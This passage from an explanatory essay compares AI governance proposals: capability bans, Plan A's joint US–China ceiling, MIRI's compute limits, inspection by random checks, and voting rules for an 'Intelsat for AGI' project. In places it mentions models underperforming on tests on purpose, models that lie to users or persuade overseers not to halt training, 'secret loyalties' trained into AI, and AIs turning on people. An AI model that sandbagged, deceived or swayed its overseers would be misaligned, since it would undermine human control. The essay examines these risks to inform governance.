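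But the test would give a very late warning. Miotti himself thinks AI is already dangerous once it is generally as capable as a person, because it can then do AI research. The test could also miss a model that is worse than a remote worker at most jobs but exceptionally good at hacking, or one that does badly on purpose. Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. Even an accurate test can only be run after at least some training, when the weights already exist and somebody may have copied them.

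Another approach is to ban particular capabilities outright. ControlAI's brief has four such bans, which would apply at any level of compute:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks
- AI whose developers can't make a robust case that it will stay within known limits
- AI that can break out of the environment it runs in
- AI that improves or develops other AI

Inspectors would still need tests to find out whether a model had broken these bans. Developers can sometimes show that a narrow model stays within limits. Miotti's example is a model that can't discuss chemistry because its training data contained none. Showing this is much harder for a general model trained on a large part of the internet.

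The ban on AI that improves other AI would be especially hard to apply. Programmers already use AI to write code, including the code for new models, so a strict ban would affect a lot of ordinary work. One reader of *A Narrow Path* said the rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to achieve much. If the ban also applied to the joint lab, it could rule out using AI for alignment research, which is one of the main reasons some people want to let AI reach human level.

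ControlAI's proposed penalties also have a gap. A regulator could revoke a developer's licence, prosecute the people responsible and delete the model. Prosecution might deter a company, but deleting the model would do little to reassure a rival state, for the reason Barnett gives.

*A Narrow Path* combines all three approaches, which makes sense because they fail in different ways. The outer ceiling would probably have to rely mostly on compute, since inspectors can't test models they don't know about. The lab could use a better measure for its inner ceiling, because its staff would know how efficient their own methods were. They could track "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, and stop for tests each time it had, say, doubled. The members would still need their own inspectors inside the lab, since otherwise they would depend on its staff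 to report when they had reached the limit.

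## Could rival states hold a ceiling while keeping their own developers?

Rival states could probably hold a ceiling without merging their AI companies, as long as training dangerous AI takes many thousands of specialised chips and both governments still want the deal. Each country would regulate its own developers and let the other side check. Two detailed designs work this way, and they begin with nearly the same steps: find the chips, put them under inspection and stop large training runs. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China then resume training and advance together to a ceiling at the level of top human experts, whereas under an agreement drafted at MIRI they stop near present capability, possibly for decades.

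### Plan A, step by step

In the Plan A scenario, an American president decides in 2028 or 2029 to seek a deal, and China accepts, partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Both countries declare where their AI chips are and take joint control of the supply of new ones. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander considers controlling the supply easy because few companies design AI chips and few factories make them. Most existing chips are in data centres that use entire power plants' worth of electricity, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The chips would then go to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter.

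All new training stops while the governments set this up, though companies can still run existing models for customers. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a consortium led by the two countries. They raise the ceiling at the same rate until it reaches expert level in the mid-2030s, then halt there. In the story, superintelligence follows in 2040, but Rodriguez and Cox note that the halt could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment.

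The consortium's main tool is "total research transparency". Companies publish what happens in their research data centres, including how they design and train their models, while customers' conversations stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the two countries would use this to decide what to regulate. Each would see the other's research, and they would discuss a ban on anything that worried them. Outside scientists could check the safety work, and the public could see which values a company had trained into its AI. A company would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm, since its competitors would get it too.

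Companies would not publish the weights of strong models. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and a secret project could use the model to start an intelligence explosion. On the scenario's default path, AI goes from expert level to superintelligence in only two months.

Plan A would not create a world regulator, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* repeats that the proposal includes no central planner for AI. No central body would therefore decide what happens when the two governments disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow.

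A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines how this could fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use, and academics suspect that the dataset also makes the AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints to handle. By the time it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it, so the method stays in use. The commenter doubts that such regulators could do more than halve the speed of algorithmic progress.

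Kokotajlo expects something closer to the American-Soviet alliance of the Second World War than to a conventional treaty, with hundreds of people in each government in constant contact. This would help them settle disputes quickly. But the wartime allies had a common enemy, and the two governments would have to fear uncontrolled AI about as much as the allies feared that enemy.

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does, which leaves a 4 to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid it. Under current conditions, he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people.

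### Data centres within the rival's reach

Both countries keep building data centres under Plan A, so a race that broke out later would start with far more compute. Plan A therefore proposes that if the deal collapses, the chips built since it was made be destroyed, which would return each side to roughly its starting position. It calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

The United States would build new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build new ones in Canada, next to the United States. The host countries would receive payments, jobs and a share in the AI economy. If the deal broke down, China could move to seize the American data centres, and the United States would destroy its own machines rather than lose them. In Canada, the roles would be reversed. The chips would also stop working unless they received regular encrypted "continue" messages from the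 rival.

A government considering cheating would know that it risked losing most of its compute. Its rival could enforce the deal without bombing anyone's home territory, which is the main improvement on the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. The two sides would also have agreed in advance on what would trigger enforcement.

One reader objected that Mongolia's entire grid supplies only about 2 gigawatts, roughly enough for two large training runs. The authors replied that countries would build new power stations there along with the data centres.

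A more serious worry is that a government might use this power for something else. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that either country could cripple the other's economy, though it would cripple its own too. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain from destroying everyone's chips.

### How far could a secret project get?

The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In the branch of the scenario where China tries this, the secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those are used for AI research, so the secret project has about 0.5% as much research compute as everyone else. One reader worked out that the secret project would reach expert level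 around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044, several years after the open projects.

These dates depend on how many chips stay hidden and how much the project can do with them. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times as many. The same commenter worries about a sudden breakthrough. Some estimates suggest that a human brain does about as much computing as one H100. If so, even a small project would have more than enough hardware for a method as efficient as the brain. A defender of the estimate replies, in the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), that leaps requiring far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. That record is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but a single such leap would be enough to break the deal.

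### What the MIRI agreement would ban

MIRI's researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. They suggest these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
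| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together | Only in monitored facilities |

The upper limit is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, according to Berg and Ho's figures. New models would therefore be trained with far less compute than today's frontier models, but people could keep using existing models.

The limit of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, fits the other two. At 40% of its theoretical speed, a cluster of that size does about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. It would reach the two training limits in:

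- 10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days
- 10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds, or five years

(Using 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both times.) A small laboratory could break the lower limit without anyone noticing, but it would need years to reach the upper one.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement and could admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. MIRI's researchers want nearly every country to join. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries alone perhaps a couple of years before another developer did. If a state pursued superintelligence,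 members would impose sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt its work if those failed.

The most controversial part is a ban on research that would make AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. The ban is meant to prevent advances that would gradually weaken the compute cap, as well as sudden jumps in capability. The researchers cite an estimate that the Transformer design cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Research on specific uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Inspectors would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work. They would also check that mid-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest a breach of the ban.

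Plan A has companies publish their algorithms so that everyone can watch, while the MIRI agreement is meant to keep anyone from discovering them. A commenter on Plan A proposed a compromise in which the United States and China would place officials in each other's laboratories and keep the results from the public. Another reader replied that if the laboratories then found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and either could use it in secret.

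### Climb to a ceiling, or stop now?

| | Plan A | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **New training** | Stops briefly, then resumes up to expert level | Small runs only |
| **New data centres** | Many, within the rival's reach | Allowed, under monitoring |
| **Research on better AI** | Published, with dangerous methods banned | Mostly banned |
| **Expected length** | About a decade, longer if alignment is unsolved | Possibly decades |
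| **Condition for going further** | Strong confidence in alignment | A safety field with a years-long record of success, and other safeguards |

One argument for continuing to raise AI capabilities under the deal is that arms agreements tend not to last. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He thinks that if the two countries did nothing for fifty years, the agreement would probably collapse and leave them where they began. Secret projects would also have more time to work, and chips and algorithms would improve until a university could train a dangerous AI. Meanwhile, the world would still face other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, without AI's help. He concludes that the two countries should get what they want from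 the deal within a decade or two.

They most want a vast amount of alignment research by expert-level AIs, but they would also become very rich. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles each year, and by 2036 only 8% of Americans still have jobs, but a public dividend more than replaces lost wages. Voters with that much to lose might defend the deal more readily than people who had given up a promising technology and received nothing.

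MIRI's researchers think that relying on AI to solve alignment within a few years would be "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". The first human-level AIs might not be able to find a solution, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Even if an AI found one, researchers would have only one chance to test it on a system able to take over.

Stopping early also makes enforcement simpler, because inspectors can focus on training. Once a dangerous model exists, or one that can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors also have to control how people run it. In November 2025 the researchers thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They warned that further progress would weaken it, and developers have had another year since then.

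Some readers doubt that Plan A's halt would hold. One found it hard to believe that people could live among millions of human-level AIs for ten years and still be free to decide whether to hand over power. The AI Futures Project answered that if its control methods failed at expert level, the two countries would have to halt at a lower capability level where control still worked. That makes the ceiling depend on evidence nobody has yet, and it could be close to MIRI's.

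Plan A presents a near-total shutdown, "Plan S", as a serious alternative that might even be better. The paper would favor Plan S if the deal were expected to last and more capable AI were expected to add little to safety research. Its preference for its own plan therefore depends as much on a political forecast as on a technical one.

A commenter suggested making a collapse less dangerous by dismantling the chip factories and the machines that equip them, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. The authors replied that this was plausibly as good as their own plan, but they worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips might then give its owner a real advantage, whereas it would matter little in a world full of data centres. MIRI's researchers considered something similar and left it out as a political compromise, although they accept that a country with plenty of chips could break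 the agreement quickly.

### Would more data centres make a collapse worse?

If deals do tend to collapse, it matters a great deal what each country has built by then. Tom Davidson makes this objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take:

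- in 2033, after two tenfold increases: 365 days ÷ 5^2 ≈ 15 days
- in 2040, after four: 365 days ÷ 5^4 ≈ 14 hours

Better algorithms would add to the danger. The consortium would have banned the most powerful ones, but companies would already have published them, so a government that broke the deal could use them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to exceed the ceiling, and any of them might do so first out of fear that another was about to.

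How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson says that if an ordinary intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

The scenario relies on Mutually Assured Compute Destruction to hold the ceiling between rival states. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, accepts in a supplement that the build-out makes sense only if verification and destruction are both reliable, and if rapid scaling brings large benefits. One can also reply that researchers would know much more about alignment by 2033, which might matter more than speed, and that whoever started an intelligence explosion could choose to slow it down.

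Davidson doubts that a rival would destroy a cheating state's data centres. The rival would have to detect the breach within days and act before the cheating state could protect the data centres or finish. A third major power would complicate this, since its data centres could not all be within easy reach of both the others.

He worries most about whether leaders would go through with destroying the data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own as well and end up further behind. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also keeps a reserve outside the scheme that matches what it had before the deal, and the American reserve is ten times the size of China's. With only the reserves left, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the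 United States to having a tenth.

Plan A would let a rival destroy a country's chip factories and advanced robots as well as its data centres, because a country that kept its factories and robots could soon replace what it had lost. By the late 2030s, these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Leaders would therefore be less willing to enforce the deal, since doing so could destroy the wealth that gives people a reason to keep it. Davidson suggests that AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wipe out most of two economies.

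Davidson would prefer to stop building chips and factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If this went badly, governments could allow more data centres later, whereas they would find it very hard to demolish valuable ones. The drawback is that large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than small ones that reason in a form people can't follow. Software also leaks to secret projects, and a reader of his essay added that governments find it much harder to control than chips. Plan A raises the leakage problem too, but *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that limiting compute would be easier to enforce than Plan A's own version.

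Davidson's objection is much weaker at the start of the deal than at the end. After one year of building at the early pace, compute would be about five times as large and an explosion about three times as fast, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take four months. Governments could still react in that time. By the late 2030s, they would be relying almost entirely on the threat of destruction, and Davidson gives good reasons to doubt that threat. He remains sympathetic to Plan A as a whole and leans towards starting with software.

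### What can inspectors check today?

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims about AI that verification could cover, such as the size of a training run, the results of safety tests or the way a company uses a finished model. Inspectors have to determine both whether declared data centres are doing what their owners say and whether there are any undeclared ones.

Rival states can already do a good deal to find undeclared compute by tracking power use and sales records. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large facilities that countries could declare. Laptops and phones don't matter for now, though they would if efficient algorithms made consumer hardware dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device can't contain one.

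Checking what a declared data centre is doing is harder. With today's technology, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Methods for remote checking are at an early stage, and tamper-resistant controls built into the chips still need development. Owners would also worry that inspectors might steal their secrets.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design published by MIRI, deals with both problems by separating the collection of evidence from its examination. Devices on the network cables record the traffic and commit the owner to a record it can't change later. Inspectors then choose records at random and examine them on computers with no outside connection, where they can rerun the computations and compare the results. This could show whether chips were training a new model or running an approved one, without letting the inspectors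 take anything away.

Random checks can be cheap because nobody has to examine everything. If a fraction f of the records shows forbidden work and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records were in breach, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. If only 0.1% were, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. This assumes that the records are complete and that inspectors can recognise a breach, and engineers have yet to prove that either would hold against a determined opponent.

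Alexander expects the technology for Plan A to take one to two years. Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, with 0.1 to 1% added to the cost of each new data centre. These estimates are for a system nobody has run at full scale. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the American government and industry set up a consortium to build test sites and then a fully verifiable data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) finds that some agreements are workable and that research now would make later ones cheaper and less of a security risk. It is more pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, but a limit on training would mostly avoid the need for such rules.

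Inspectors have an easier job at first under the MIRI agreement than under Plan A. They mainly have to tell training from ordinary use and measure the size of each training run, though the research ban would still depend on interviews and informants. Under Plan A they also have to judge how capable each new model is and whether a published method is dangerous. They have to work faster too, because random checks over several weeks might catch a cheat who needed years to train a forbidden model but would be far too slow if an intelligence explosion took a day.

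Governments would not have to choose between the two designs straight away, because both start by finding the chips and halting large training runs. They could delay the new data centres until inspectors had shown in realistic tests that they could catch a breach within hours.

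## Is one project safer than several, and does shared ownership help?

It is unclear whether one project would be safer than several. A merged project would end the race among American companies and would probably be harder to steal from, but it would give whoever ran it far more power. Shared ownership could make that power less dangerous by giving other governments some influence over the project, but shared ownership would not create a capability ceiling. In the most detailed plan for a shared project, the United States could start ever larger training runs without any of its partners' votes.

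### Would merging the labs reduce racing?

A national crash program and a single international lab can both involve centralisation, the merging of several frontier AI efforts into one. In their December 2024 essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and Hadshar call AI development centralised only if one project does all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Having a regulator approve each company's large training runs is not enough, so Plan A, which has several developers under joint limits, is not centralised in this sense.

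Merging the American labs would leave them no domestic competitors to race, but the gain might be small. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow the companies down even without a merger. Competition also does some good, because rivals look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible. Readers of the essay disputed how much this is worth. One reported seeing no race to the top on safety, and added in 2025 that customers had kept using capable models that blatantly lied to them. Davidson agreed that this was evidence against relying on customers, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better.

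The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A faster American project could make the race less intense, because a long lead leaves room to slow down. Pooling the industry's chips would lengthen the lead if nothing else changed. But China might merge its own developers in response, and might do so more efficiently. An American project would probably also have more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause, however far ahead it was.

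Some people would welcome the bureaucracy. One reader thought the essay had missed the most important consideration, that centralisation might slow AI down a great deal, as the reader believed it had slowed nuclear fusion. This reader said many small fusion projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, until supporters of one reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government money for about half a century. Another reader blamed fusion's slow progress on materials and electronics that did not exist yet. Davidson replied that he didn't favour slowness that also made a project less competent, since competent people would have to decide which safety work came first.

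### Would one project be harder to steal from?

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, and the government would probably protect it as it protects military secrets. Davidson and Hadshar accept this but expect a more important target to attract earlier and more serious attacks. The project might also employ more people than the labs it replaced, which would give a spy agency more people to recruit. In their example, three labs with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000. They conclude that centralisation would do more to keep model weights from criminals and smaller states than from China, which is more skilled than most thieves and would have a stronger motive than before.

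Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. One commenter supposed that a spy agency had a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If it had to divide its efforts among three labs, its chance against each might fall to 33%. Its chance of succeeding at least once would still be:

1 − (1 − 0.33)^3 ≈ 70%

For three labs to be as safe together as the single project, the chance of theft at each would have to be below 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or about 21%.

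This calculation treats the three attacks as independent. If one government agency secured all three labs to the same standard, the attacks would tend to succeed or fail together, and the total risk would be lower. The weakest lab might also have the least valuable model. But people who want several labs to balance power need the labs to be roughly equal, and then even the weakest has a model worth stealing.

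Hadshar and Davidson answer that whether security is good enough matters more than whether a single project would be more secure. They expect the US government could protect between two and five projects against foreign intelligence services. They say their case against centralisation becomes much weaker if they are wrong about that.

### How much power would one project have?

Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else might have only much weaker ones. It would probably also be closer to the White House, because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with other labs.

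All this would make a coup easier. The people in charge could train "secret loyalties" into the AI so that its advice subtly favoured them, and few outsiders could detect this. They could also keep the most capable system to themselves.

Congress could write rules against such abuses. It could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, for example, or forbid the project to lobby politicians and buy media companies. Davidson and Hadshar consider rules less reliable than competition. A company that withholds its best model loses customers to its rivals, whereas a monopoly that does so only breaks a rule. They had not seen a convincing explanation of what would make the project obey its rules once it was enormously powerful.

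They therefore think, very tentatively, that centralisation would do more harm than good, but that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Their view also depends on how they rank the dangers, since they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Kokotajlo, who is far more worried about misaligned AI, could accept everything they say about power and still prefer a single project.

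### More attempts, more accidents?

A commenter argued for fewer projects by comparing each one to a draw from an urn of safe and disastrous AIs. More draws make at least one disaster more likely, as in the earlier example of 20 competing labs. The commenter doubted that a safe AI built a few months earlier would help much, because killing people is easier than protecting them.

Davidson replied that one careful lab could improve everyone's chances by solving the alignment problem and sharing the solution, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AIs that seek power. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that companies would share such valuable knowledge with competitors.

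Which of them is right probably depends on how dangerous the AIs are. As long as no AI can cause a global disaster, another lab is mostly another chance to learn something. It becomes more of a risk once a single bad system could do irreversible harm. Davidson expects roughly this reversal as AI becomes superhuman. He later commented that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six.

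### What would a state-run project need built in?

The leaders of a single project could set one rule for when to stop, without fearing that a less careful American competitor would ignore it. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how such a rule could work but takes no position on whether to centralise.

Any technician who saw signs of imminent danger could ask a designated contact to halt the training run. The contact would have no dealings with the model, so the model could not persuade them not to stop. The technician would have to justify the halt to the project's audit and risk teams within about an hour, and a credible threat would reach the board a few hours later. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

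The board would also control a series of checkpoints:

- before a training run starts
- after pre-training
- before staff use the model in their own research
- before the model gets access to more data, computers or other systems

At each checkpoint, technical staff would present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk of going further is acceptable. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Nobody can yet write a sound safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A national project that followed these rules strictly would have its own capability ceiling, even if its rivals had none.

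To guard against bias, a separate team would estimate the risks so that managers did not assess their own work. Analysts outside the project would track China's progress, because the project's own staff might exaggerate it to justify going faster. The project would also limit how much AI could speed up its research, since work that went 30 times faster might need 30 times as many hours of human review.

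These safeguards work best against accidents and haste, and are much weaker against the government itself. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the board like the one that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president would nominate up to five experts for the Senate to confirm, with no more than three from one party. The project would also have a plan for responding to an attempted coup by its own members, which might involve an emergency shutdown or the army. That could stop a rogue manager, but probably not a president who commands the army and nominated the board. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider problem of concentrated power to others. Solving it would require giving someone outside the national government, such as private shareholders or other countries, real power over the project.

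### Should companies keep control?

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes an arrangement close to the present one. Companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. A foreign state, even a rival such as China, might own up to 20% of a company. The United States would promise not to seize the companies, which would keep some of their data centres abroad to make seizure less rewarding.

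This arrangement relies on property law, which courts already know how to enforce, instead of an untested new institution. Wealthy and powerful investors in many countries would have a reason to defend the companies' independence. A rival government that expected a share of the profits might also be less inclined to sabotage the work.

Bostrom argues that open investment would also be fairer than a national project, since an American project would exclude about 96% of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. An American project would score about 0.96 worldwide, even if every American had an equal stake, while global share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Both are extremely unequal by this measure, and the poorest people would own nothing under either.

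Shares also don't necessarily bring control. Founders can keep the shares with the most votes, and the American government could still forbid a company to sell its best systems abroad. Bostrom holds the view without great conviction and leaves open whether there should be one company or many. Open investment wouldn't set a capability ceiling either. Governments could add one through regulation or a treaty, but they would be imposing it on companies whose shareholders mostly wanted larger profits.

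### How would "Intelsat for AGI" work?

Other governments are a more promising check on a national project than shareholders, because they have armies, territory and, in some cases, factories that the project needs. William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" proposal would give them a formal role. As Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises it, the United States would run the project from day to day, while its partners would have real influence over a few decisions.

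The Forethought plan would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the chip industry depends on them. Taiwan would not be a founder, which MacAskill hopes would make it easier for China to join later.

Other countries and very large companies could buy shares. Members would need the project's approval to train models above 10^27 FLOP outside it, and would accept checks that those models could not do much to automate AI research. Countries that stayed out but kept to the compute limit would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

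The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, so that it was far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. MacAskill accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result. He particularly wants extra time once AIs can do safety research, because he thinks people could control AIs of about human level, or pay them, even if their alignment was imperfect.

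The United States accepted a similar bargain in the original Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with about 60% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for important decisions. For some decisions, such as those on budgets and launches, it needed only another 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay those decisions but not prevent them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

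Satellites were a much easier case, however. They were less important to the military than AGI would be, and the United States expected its lead to shrink. It was therefore willing to promise its partners a new agreement, which from 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40%. MacAskill's draft treaty includes a similar promise, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But an intelligence explosion could be over long before those five years were up, and it might leave the United States so powerful that it had no reason to give anything up.

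### Working out the votes

Votes in the Forethought plan depend on ownership. The equity is divided as follows:

| Owner | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States can block any major decision because the other members have only 48% of the votes. To pass one, it needs another 14.7 percentage points and the support of five other founders. The eight other founders have 15 points between them, so if they all voted with the United States, the decision would pass by a third of a point. Any four of them could block a major decision.

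The result changes if companies buy shares, because only countries can vote. If companies bought all 23%, and the rules counted only shares with votes, the American share would be:

52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 67.5%

That is just over two-thirds. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and some of these countries would not be members.

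| Who buys the 23% | If the 10% carries votes | If the 10% carries no votes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 52% American | 58% American |
| Companies | 67.5% American | 78% American |

The United States would have two-thirds of the votes once companies had bought 22 of the 23 percentage points, or 12 if the 10% carried no votes. Its partners would then depend entirely on the rule that six founders must agree to block major decisions they opposed. MacAskill includes this rule in his summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty, so under the draft the United States could then pass major decisions alone, including amendments to the treaty.

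The founders could easily fix this by restoring the missing rule or by measuring the two-thirds against all equity rather than only voting shares. With the second fix, if companies held the full 23%, the United States would still need 14.7 points from the 25 that other countries held.

China would have little say in any of these cases. Even if it bought every share open to newcomers, it would hold only about 24% of the equity. It could block a major decision only if companies had bought no equity and other shareholders voted with it. It would also lack a founder's other powers. The plan is therefore a way for America's allies to restrain America, and it offers China, America's main rival, money and promises instead of control.

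### Checks that don't depend on votes

Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could block any penalty against itself. MacAskill therefore proposes physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States tried to take them over after building AGI.

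MacAskill does not specify whether one country could use the kill switches alone. If it could, New Zealand would be able to stop an American superintelligence project, which the United States would be unlikely to accept. Bostrom describes a compromise in which data centres keep running only while enough countries send them signed messages. No single country could then stop the work, but several together could. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, MacAskill concedes that the United States might reject kill switches altogether. The milder alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. A partner could then withdraw its own chips, but the American ones would keep running.

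The founders would also encrypt the model weights so that six of them would have to cooperate to unlock a model. Shamir's Secret Sharing can do this. Software hides the key as a point on a random polynomial curve of degree five and gives each founder a different point on the curve. Any six founders can reconstruct the curve and find the key, but five would learn nothing about it.

This protects weights in storage much better than weights in use. At least with ordinary methods, staff have to decrypt a model before running it. Half of the computers would be in the United States, so once the founders had unlocked a model there, American officials could try to copy it from the running machines. A kill switch would not erase that copy, and the American government could run it on chips outside the project.

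Even with these gaps, the safeguards partly answer Davidson and Hadshar's question about what would make a powerful project obey its rules. Foreign governments would have a physical way to stop it and a strong reason to do so, since they might otherwise lose their independence. They would still have to be willing to defy a country that many of them rely on for defence.

### Who could hold a ceiling?

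The Forethought plan limits AI development outside the project but not inside it. Its list of major decisions, which need more than a simple majority, covers the choice of developer, the rules that guide the AI's behaviour, the deployment of models and the release of their weights. Larger training runs aren't on the list, so a simple majority could apparently approve them. The outside limit isn't on the list either, so the United States could probably raise it alone.

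| Decision | United States alone | Other members without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start or refuse a larger training run | Can decide | Cannot decide |
| Change the 10^27 FLOP limit | Can decide | Cannot decide |
| Deploy a model | Can block | Can block, but not approve |
| Punish a member that breaks the treaty | Can block | Can block, but not approve |

(The table assumes that the United States has 52% of the votes and that the rule on founders applies.)

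An American government that wanted a ceiling could therefore keep one in place for as long as it liked. But its partners could not vote to stop a training run they considered reckless. They would have to consider using the kill switches, which would be a drastic way to object to one experiment.

A less drastic option for the other founders might be to refuse to let the project deploy a model. If "deploy" includes use by the project's own researchers, four founders could prevent a new model from being used to develop its successor, which would make an intelligence explosion much less likely. They could not prevent this if "deploy" means only release to customers. The draft treaty does not settle which meaning applies. One way to settle it is to make internal use a separate decision that needs a supermajority, as Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints do.

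The treaty also requires a responsible scaling policy, which makes further development depend on safety measures. The policy could include a capability ceiling and would need two-thirds of the votes to pass. But the United States could block any version it disliked, and the treaty has no procedure for deciding whether the project has met the policy's conditions. If this were treated as an ordinary decision, the United States would be judging its own progress.

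MacAskill wants to restrain some kinds of AI more than others. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that such projects should speed up helpful abilities and limit only the most dangerous ones, especially AI research. A lasting limit on AI's ability to do AI research would work much like a ceiling, because it would stop AI from building more capable AI. But the Intelsat plan applies that limit only outside the project, which would itself go on to build superintelligence.

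The founders could turn the plan into a capped project by adding larger training runs to the list of major decisions. Each increase would then need American consent, another 14.7 percentage points of the vote and the support of five other founders. They would need a separate rule that made pauses easier to approve.

### Is this better than a purely American project?

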